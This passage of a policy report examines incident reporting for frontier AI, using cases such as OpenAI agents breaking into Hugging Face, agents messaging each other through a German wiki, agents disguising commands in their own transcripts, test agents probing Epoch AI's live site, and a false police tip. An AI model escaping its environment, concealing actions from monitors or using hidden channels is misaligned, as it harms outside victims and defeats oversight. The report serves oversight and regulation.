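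OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

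The amount of material was another limit. Even working every day, each of the three people would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day to finish them all. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A regulator with 40 safety staff would also have to give much of the reading to AI agents.

The investigation mainly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's internal inquiry and its planned fixes. It therefore explains how the agents came to attack Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's training produced models that would do this, or whether the fixes will work. METR wants future investigations to answer both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators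 would check whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing the basic facts first.

### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Cornelißen notes that the requests went mostly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office, and that in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named both as recipients, along with several Chinese companies (Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*).

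Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises what the Commission then wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
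- whether new models are becoming harder to monitor

The authority should ask the first two questions on the first day, because European victims cannot protect themselves until somebody identifies them. The Commission may have asked these questions informally in July. If it did, it evidently did not get a full answer, and an authority can do little about an incomplete answer to an informal question.

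Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies. However, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By its own account, then, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, though Bloomberg's sources expected it to open one in December or January.

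Those sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the Commission would not have to prove that the Hugging Face break-in was a reportable incident. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such a failure, because of its exemption for research.

The Commission also expects a report to explain what the company will do next. Responding to questions about a report from OpenAI, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan. Hennis says that OpenAI's report concerned the German-language wiki, and so does Cornelißen, citing Reuters. Euractiv may therefore have been wrong to say that OpenAI filed no report about the wiki.

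### Checking the repairs

The authority has to test a company's repairs to know whether they work. It could run the same kind of agent in the repaired environment and count the escapes. If 100 runs produce none, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate all 100 runs would be clean about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, and a 3% rate would mean 600 escapes among 20,000 agents.

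To be similarly confident that fewer than one agent in 10,000 escapes, the authority would need about 30,000 clean runs. It could hardly pay for that after every incident, so it would have to require the company to do the runs and then inspect a sample. In an open letter about the EU's rules in general, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about themselves. GovAI recommends requiring developers to write a plan for fixing each failure and having somebody check whether they carried it out.

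### Which evidence has to survive

Investigators can test a repair only if they know what failed, and the records that show this may disappear before anyone asks for them. In Hale's list of the ten federal practices, collecting and keeping evidence comes just before shutting down the unwanted activity. A company shouldn't let an attack continue while it copies records, but it can often pause an agent and save its environment instead of deleting both.

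For an escape like the one in July, an investigator would want at least:

- the agents' transcripts, including their commands and reasoning
- network records from a system that the agents could not reach
- the exact model, instructions and safeguards in use
- every alert, with a note of who saw it and what they did
- the training records and saved earlier versions of the model, which might show where the behaviour began

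The separate network records matter because agents may tamper with their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such a substitution, though always on a small scale. An investigator who relied only on transcripts could miss the actions an agent had concealed, so the victim's server logs are a useful check.

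The rules on how long to keep evidence vary. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. CISA has proposed two years for companies that report under CIRCIA. The five-year and two-year periods help only once a company knows that something happened, and what survives until then depends on its ordinary deletion schedule.

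| Incident | Time before the company noticed | Logs left after 90 days? | After a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic model and the Philadelphia tip | 72 days | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and an outside organisation | Six to eight months | No | Yes |

A year therefore seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs of agents that companies run themselves. These logs contain few private conversations with customers, so privacy is a weaker objection than it would be for a chatbot. Storage would still cost money. GovAI wants regulators to specify which data developers must keep. NIST's list of future tasks includes evidence collection and an update of its main guide to handling cyber-incidents.

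### What victims need

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is a little harsh, since the guidance tells developers to coordinate with affected parties. But developers can ignore it, and victims of the 2026 incidents have reason to complain. Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself, and Services Australia waited at least 29 days for OpenAI's email.

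The victim of a break-in by an AI agent needs to know when and how the agent got in, what it copied, where the copies are now and whether it left anything behind. The developer's logs contain most of the answers. An authority with the power to demand those logs could get the answers for a small organisation that has no lawyers where the developer is based. It could also insist that the developer tell victims about the incident before telling the public.

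Victims also have to know whom to call, but a website owner who sees strange requests may be unable to tell whether they came from a criminal or from an AI company's test. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer. Agents could, for example, carry an identifier that website owners could look up, although an agent trying to hide might remove it.

None of the reporting rules compensates anyone. A victim who wants the developer to pay for repairs has to negotiate or sue.

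### A crash investigator for AI

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of METR's report posted on the web forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access the NTSB has after an air accident, by law if necessary.

The NTSB is separate from the regulator, the FAA. It can demand records and examine wreckage, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It looks for the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the aircraft, but their lawyers can't take part. The law bars people suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, though they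 can use the underlying facts.

Within six weeks of the January 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB called for restrictions on helicopters near the airport. It published its full findings a year later and strongly criticised the FAA, which would have been much harder for a regulator investigating itself.

Investigators at a similar board for AI could decide for themselves what to examine and publish, so they could have looked at OpenAI's training and repairs. They could also examine the regulator's part in a failure, for example if the AI Office had accepted a company's safety plan shortly before the plan failed. Engineers might speak more freely to investigators who were not preparing a fine. Other developers would be able to read the findings, whereas the EU's rules do not require companies to share what they learn, as GovAI points out.

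There are also good reasons to hesitate before creating an investigation board. Plane crashes are rare and obvious, but OpenAI alone told California of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in testing. A board would have to choose a few to investigate, and the choice might be political. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to investigate one work for the companies that make them, or hope to. The company could replace the model before a full inquiry ended, although early findings would help with that. A board that does not assign blame also cannot replace the police or the courts when a company has been reckless.

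The United States tried something similar for cyberattacks with the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, which brought together officials and security experts from industry. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from stealing US officials' emails. But the board had no power to demand documents, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. An AI board would need both that power and a legal basis that a new administration could not easily remove.

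Lawmakers could get many of the benefits without creating a board. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An approved organisation such as METR could carry them out, with a right to the evidence and final say over its own report. It would still need funding that did not depend on the companies.

### Two reports that nobody required

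In November 2026 two small organisations published detailed reports of an incident, though no law required them to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes what happened. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They searched for hidden pages, tried to send commands to the site's database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they noticed, found the real address and returned to the live site twice.

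Trajectory admitted in its report that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch published its own account on the same day and proposed that testers should, at a minimum, get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

Neely argues that this kind of openness can work before regulation arrives. Insurers paid inspectors to judge the safety of ships and electrical goods long before governments did. But those insurers lost money when a ship sank, and it is not clear who would have a similar incentive to check AI. Neely also thinks Trajectory was open largely because it knew Epoch would publish. That pressure disappears when the victim has not noticed the break-in, as with the Medicare portal, or when the developer is much more powerful than the victim.

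Still, the two reports are useful to other organisations. At both Trajectory and OpenAI, the trouble began when agents given an impossible task, deliberately at Trajectory and by accident at OpenAI, looked outside their test for a way to complete it. Two cases do not prove a general rule, but a body that collected such reports could warn every tester to watch for this pattern.

### Replies, summaries and other countries

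The authority should also reply to the company that reported the incident. It could tell the company whether the event met the reporting threshold, which missing facts would have helped, and when the case is closed. Publishing the answer about the threshold would help every developer. The AI Office could publish one for the Hugging Face break-in, since lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

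California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due in 2027, and the attorney general must publish a separate summary of employee reports. Besides totals, the state could publish how long it took to respond, how many reports led to an investigation and how many repairs somebody had checked. These figures would show whether the state was doing its job without revealing anything about a company's technology.

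Companies can also exchange warnings without waiting for a regulator. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, runs such an exchange for its members. Warnings shared this way can spread faster than an official report, but they may not reach a victim outside the group.

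Sharing reports between countries is the least developed part of the process. In the Medicare case, the American and Australian governments had no agreed procedure to follow. According to Uuk, Virkkunen is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The signatories of the open letter want the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format for incident reports with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The format would let authorities compare cases, but it does not require anyone to send reports.

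AI regulators could adapt a procedure from aviation. Under an international agreement, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the plane can each send a representative. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and American officials would have helped it get OpenAI's logs. Governments would first have to agree on where an incident happens when the agent runs in one country and the server is in another. The victim's country seems the better choice, because its authorities have the strongest reason to find out what happened. Governments would also need to promise to keep trade secrets and unrepaired flaws confidential, or the developer's country would have an excuse to withhold the logs.

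## A worked design for frontier-AI incident reports

Governments that want better incident reports can draw on several published proposals. Most combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, but they differ on which companies to cover, whether to include events that hurt nobody, and who should see the reports.

### What the proposals recommend

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes three kinds of reporting that would run side by side. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report other incidents, and journalists and members of the public could report whatever they saw. According to the paper, voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It therefore recommends national minimum requirements that each agency can adapt. CSET, the Georgetown University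 think tank that published the paper, later added a list of standard components for mandatory reports.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and argues that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment. A company that expects a fine has little reason to report its mistakes voluntarily, so a government with both aims may need two systems. Wei and Heim also doubt that AI companies would join a voluntary system like the one NASA runs for pilots. The US railway regulator created a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Competition may make AI developers equally reluctant, and they lack the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other programmes.

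*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share information about risks, harms and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers that also contribute reports. Only the government would see how a company trains its models. Access to other developers' information gives companies a reason to join, but a developer outside the group might not learn of a danger that its own models share.

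Some proposals would collect information before anything goes wrong. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that developers and researchers tell a government coordinator when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The coordinator would alert agencies that could prepare, for instance by using the same model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. These reports would be useful, but an ability has no date or victim to enter on an incident form, so they probably need a separate channel.

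In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to laws that cover only models above a certain training size. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, usually can't see what people do with it. Matias and Zhang would instead base coverage on how independently a system acts, where it runs and which tools it can use. They would also collect reports from every company in the supply chain.

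### Existing report forms

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's common format. The paper selects 29 items from 88 candidates found in four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a database of product recalls. Most of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources. The format also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm.

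Sidhu and colleagues designed a template for reports that a company can update. The initial report gets an identification number that links it to follow-up reports and a final one. For dates and numbers, the company marks whether the answer is known, estimated or unknown, so it can report early without claiming to be certain.

The template would still need changes to cover a break-in by an agent. It has no field for whether the danger is continuing or whether the company has told the victim. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but not software engineering or security testing, so a company reporting the Hugging Face break-in would have to tick "other".

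### An illustrative design

This design is an illustration, not an existing or proposed law. It covers frontier developers and other companies that run large numbers of agents, even if they use someone else's model. Most reports go to a single national desk, so that a company doesn't have to work out which agency is responsible during an emergency. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works this way. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each one to the right agency (Wei and Heim).

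| | Urgent report | Control-incident report | Near-miss batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible threat to someone's life, or an agent that breaks into an outside system or does something there that others must act to undo | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its limits, without outside harm | An event creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not cause one |
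| Recipient | Police for a threat from a user; otherwise the national desk and the affected organisation | The national desk | A research body that cannot impose penalties |
| Deadline | A call within 4 hours, then written reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | 5 days | Every three months |
| Minimum fields | What happened, who or what is in danger, whether the danger continues, and a contact who can answer questions | Model version, dates, the agent's actions, the limit it breached and the safeguard that failed | Type of event, model version, what prevented an incident, severity and number of similar cases |
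| Protection | No penalty for an honest report that turns out to be wrong | The report stays out of court, but the original logs do not | No penalties based on the batch, and no company names in shared findings |

The four hours start when the company has good reason to suspect a break-in, even if it has not confirmed every detail. For a user who may be planning violence, they start when the company's trained investigators conclude that the threat is credible, and executives cannot overrule that conclusion. The company gives the police the user's identity and the relevant passages, but gives the national desk only a count of such referrals.

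The triggers describe what an agent did, with no exemption for tests or unreleased models, because companies tend to use any exception in a rule. Wei and Heim cite research on American states whose data-breach laws exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report thefts of such data even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

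The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require a company to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong. The illustrative design allows five days for a control incident that stays inside the company, because no outsider needs a warning. This lets staff prioritize calls about people and systems still in danger.

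Near-miss batches go to a separate body because companies may be more candid with one that cannot fine them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has suggested that NIST could run a confidential reporting system for AI incidents. Companies covered by the design must submit the batches, since a voluntary system might attract as few members as the one for railways. Other developers and testing laboratories can join voluntarily and receive the shared findings in return, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. But urgent warnings go to everyone at risk, whether or not they contribute.

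Anyone else can report through a public form. Many people will instead complain to the company whose app they use. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the seller or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A company that builds an app on another company's model would therefore have to pass serious complaints to both the model's developer and the national desk.

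### How an urgent report develops

Suppose an agent leaves its test environment on a Sunday night and copies a password from a hospital's server. An engineer notices on Monday at 08:30. By 12:30 the company has called the hospital and the national desk. Its written reports might then look like this:

| Field | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident | Estimated: Sunday night | Known: Sunday, 23:10 | No change |
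| What the agent reached | Unknown | Estimated: one server with staff records | Known: one server, no patient records |
| Whether the danger continues | Unknown: the password may still work | Known: the hospital changed the password on Monday | Known: no later use of the old password |
| Cause | Unknown | Estimated: a faulty network filter | Known: an engineer had disabled the filter for another test |
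| Repair | The company has paused all similar tests | A new filter is in place | An outside tester has checked the filter |

The first report contains three unknowns, but the hospital can still change the password on Monday. If the company had waited until it knew the cause, the password might have kept working for weeks.

### What the design would cost

Suppose ten developers file reports at the following rates, and that staff at the national desk and the research body read every entry.

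| Type of report | Reports per developer each year | Staff hours per report | Total hours for ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 2 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Control incident | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Near miss | 500 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| **Total** | **522** | | **10,500** |

If each person works 1,600 hours a year, this takes about seven people. The figures exclude police referrals, which would be far more numerous. OpenAI alone makes about 15 a week.

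The number of near misses is the least certain figure. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, which would mean up to 600 for two urgent incidents. That is close to the assumed 500, but AI agents can attempt far more tasks than people, so the ratio may be much higher. With ten times as many near misses, the total rises to 33,000 hours, or about 21 people spending three quarters of their time on near misses.

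Batching can prevent this if staff don't read every entry. Suppose they spend 15 hours checking each quarterly batch for errors and patterns, and another 25 hours reading 50 of its entries. Ten developers would send a total of 40 batches a year, so staff would spend 1,600 hours on them however many entries they contain.

| Near misses per developer each year | Staff read every entry | Staff read 50 entries per batch |
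|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,500 hours, about 7 people | 9,600 hours, 6 people |
| 5,000 | 33,000 hours, about 21 people | 9,600 hours, 6 people |

The drawback is that staff may overlook a serious entry. If they choose 50 entries at random, they have a 40% chance of reading any particular one in a batch of 125, but only a 4% chance in a batch of 1,250. It would be better for software to rank the entries by severity and for staff to read the 30 most serious and another 20 chosen at random.

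Staff would read 80 random entries a year from each developer to check whether companies are describing real control incidents as near misses. If 5% of a developer's entries were really control incidents, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. At 1%, it would be about 55%.

Control incidents could also be more common than the table assumes, since OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control to California. If every developer had 80 control incidents a year instead of 20, the desk would need another 12,000 hours, or seven or eight more people. Batching would not help, because each incident needs individual attention. The desk could shorten its review of the mildest ones, but only after agreeing on severity scores with the companies.

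Keeping one person on duty to answer a telephone line at all hours takes five or six employees, because a year has 8,760 hours. With 20 urgent reports a year, the phone would ring about once every 18 days. It would be cheaper to use an existing emergency centre and give its staff a short list of questions and an AI specialist to call.

The design would cost about $1.5 million a year if it used an existing emergency centre, or about $3 million if it had its own night staff, assuming $250,000 per employee including overheads. These totals exclude the companies' work and any full investigation. Ten investigators working for six months on one major incident would add about 8,000 hours, nearly as much as all the other work combined.

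A government could also introduce the design gradually. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of clearly defined harms and widening it after reviewing the reports. GovAI would include near misses from the start. A reasonable compromise would be to require urgent and control-incident reports from the start and collect batches of near-miss reports from a few developers for a year. The year of collection would replace the guesses in the table with real numbers before every company had to take part.

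### The Hugging Face break-in

Under this design, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, however serious the damage, because its agents gained access to another company's systems. OpenAI would have had four hours to call, and its later reports would have had to explain what failed. However, Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, so it would have learned little from the call.

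The design probably would not have prevented the attack, which began only three days after the agents started leaving each other messages. Even if OpenAI had noticed the messages on the first day, it would have had five days to file a control-incident report. A shorter deadline might not have helped either, since only OpenAI could have stopped the agents quickly. Companies therefore also need an internal rule to pause agents that exceed their limits, without waiting for an authority's reply.

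In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. If the reports on both cases had a field for agents communicating through an unapproved channel, an analyst could connect two events that otherwise look different. The national desk could then tell other developers to check for such channels in their own tests.

### The false police tip

The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows why the trigger for an urgent report covers more than break-ins. Anthropic could have argued that Claude breached no limit, because it used a public form and its instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip still required an urgent report because the trigger includes actions that others must act to undo, and the police would have had to discard the tip to avoid following a false lead in a murder case.

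Anthropic would have called the police the day it found the tip, which would have saved nine days but not the 72 days before that.

The design would have helped more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency. The national desk could also have found the agency's security team, so that the warning did not sit in a public inbox.

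### The Tumbler Ridge account

The result for the Tumbler Ridge account depends on a disputed fact. If OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat in June 2025, as the plaintiffs allege, the company would have had to call the Canadian police within four hours.

If the investigators did not find a credible threat, the design would have changed nothing at the time. A regulator could inspect cases the company closed without a referral, but that is a slow and uncertain safeguard. If the company closed 1,000 such cases a year and an inspector read 100 at random, the inspector would have a 10% chance of seeing any particular case, perhaps months later. Inspections are better at showing that the referral threshold is generally too high than at preventing a particular attack.

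The design also could not have produced a report about the shooter's second account, because OpenAI did not connect it with the first until after the killings.

### When nobody detects the event

The false tip and the second account show that the design's main weakness is that a company can report only what it notices. A strict reporting law could make this worse, because a company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents to report than one that hardly looks. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

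The law would therefore need separate rules about detection. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how quickly they detect incidents, and that missing a target could lead to an outside audit. A regulator could also require regular searches of agents' logs, using network records that the agents cannot alter. Such records matter because training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, as Matias and Zhang point out.

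Incidents involving open models are even harder to detect. If somebody runs such a model on a private computer, there may be no company with logs to search. The only people likely to notice an attack are its victims and the security teams that help them, and they may not know that an AI model was involved. The design would have to rely mainly on the public form and the existing CERTs to learn of these incidents, and it would probably miss many of them.

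### How to tell whether the channel works

The total number of reports is a poor measure of success because it can rise when there are more incidents, when companies search harder for them, or when companies report more defensively. Three other measures are more informative.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from each event until the company notices it | A fall from months to days | It rises when a company finds old incidents |
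| Share of reports acted on | Reports that lead to a warning, repair, investigation or arrest, divided by all reports of that type | A high share for urgent reports | Staff may count trivial responses as action |
| Share first learned from outsiders | Incidents that victims, researchers or journalists find first, divided by all known incidents | A falling share | It also falls if outsiders stop looking |

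**Detection delay.** In three of the 2026 cases, companies took up to 54 days, 72 days and six to eight months to notice what their agents had done. The median is 72 days, too long for a warning to prevent harm. But Anthropic found the oldest of these cases only because it searched its records again, and a regulator should not penalise it for searching. Publishing separate delay figures for new incidents and for those found by searching old logs would be fairer.

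The share of reports that lead to action should differ by type of report. If most urgent reports lead to no action, companies are probably over-reporting. If nearly all of them lead to action, companies may be holding back doubtful cases that they should have reported. The share can be much lower for near misses, which are useful mainly when considered together. The national desk should send each company its own figures so that the company can adjust its reporting threshold.

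**Share of incidents first learned of from outsiders.** Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and independent researchers raised the RubyGems case. If outsiders keep finding incidents first, companies are either not detecting them or not reporting them.

Comparing the companies' reports with what outsiders find can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The companies reported half of the incidents outsiders found. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total is about 80. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 30 are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because a dramatic incident is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists.

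A regulator can test detection more directly by staging harmless incidents. With the agreement of a few senior people at the company, an inspector could have an agent leave its test environment and enter a dummy server, then measure how long staff took to notice and report it. If they caught 15 of 20 staged escapes, the estimated sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 89%. Real escapes may be harder to catch than staged ones, particularly if the agent is trying to hide. But a company that misses many staged escapes is probably missing real ones too, and the regulator would learn this before anyone got hurt.
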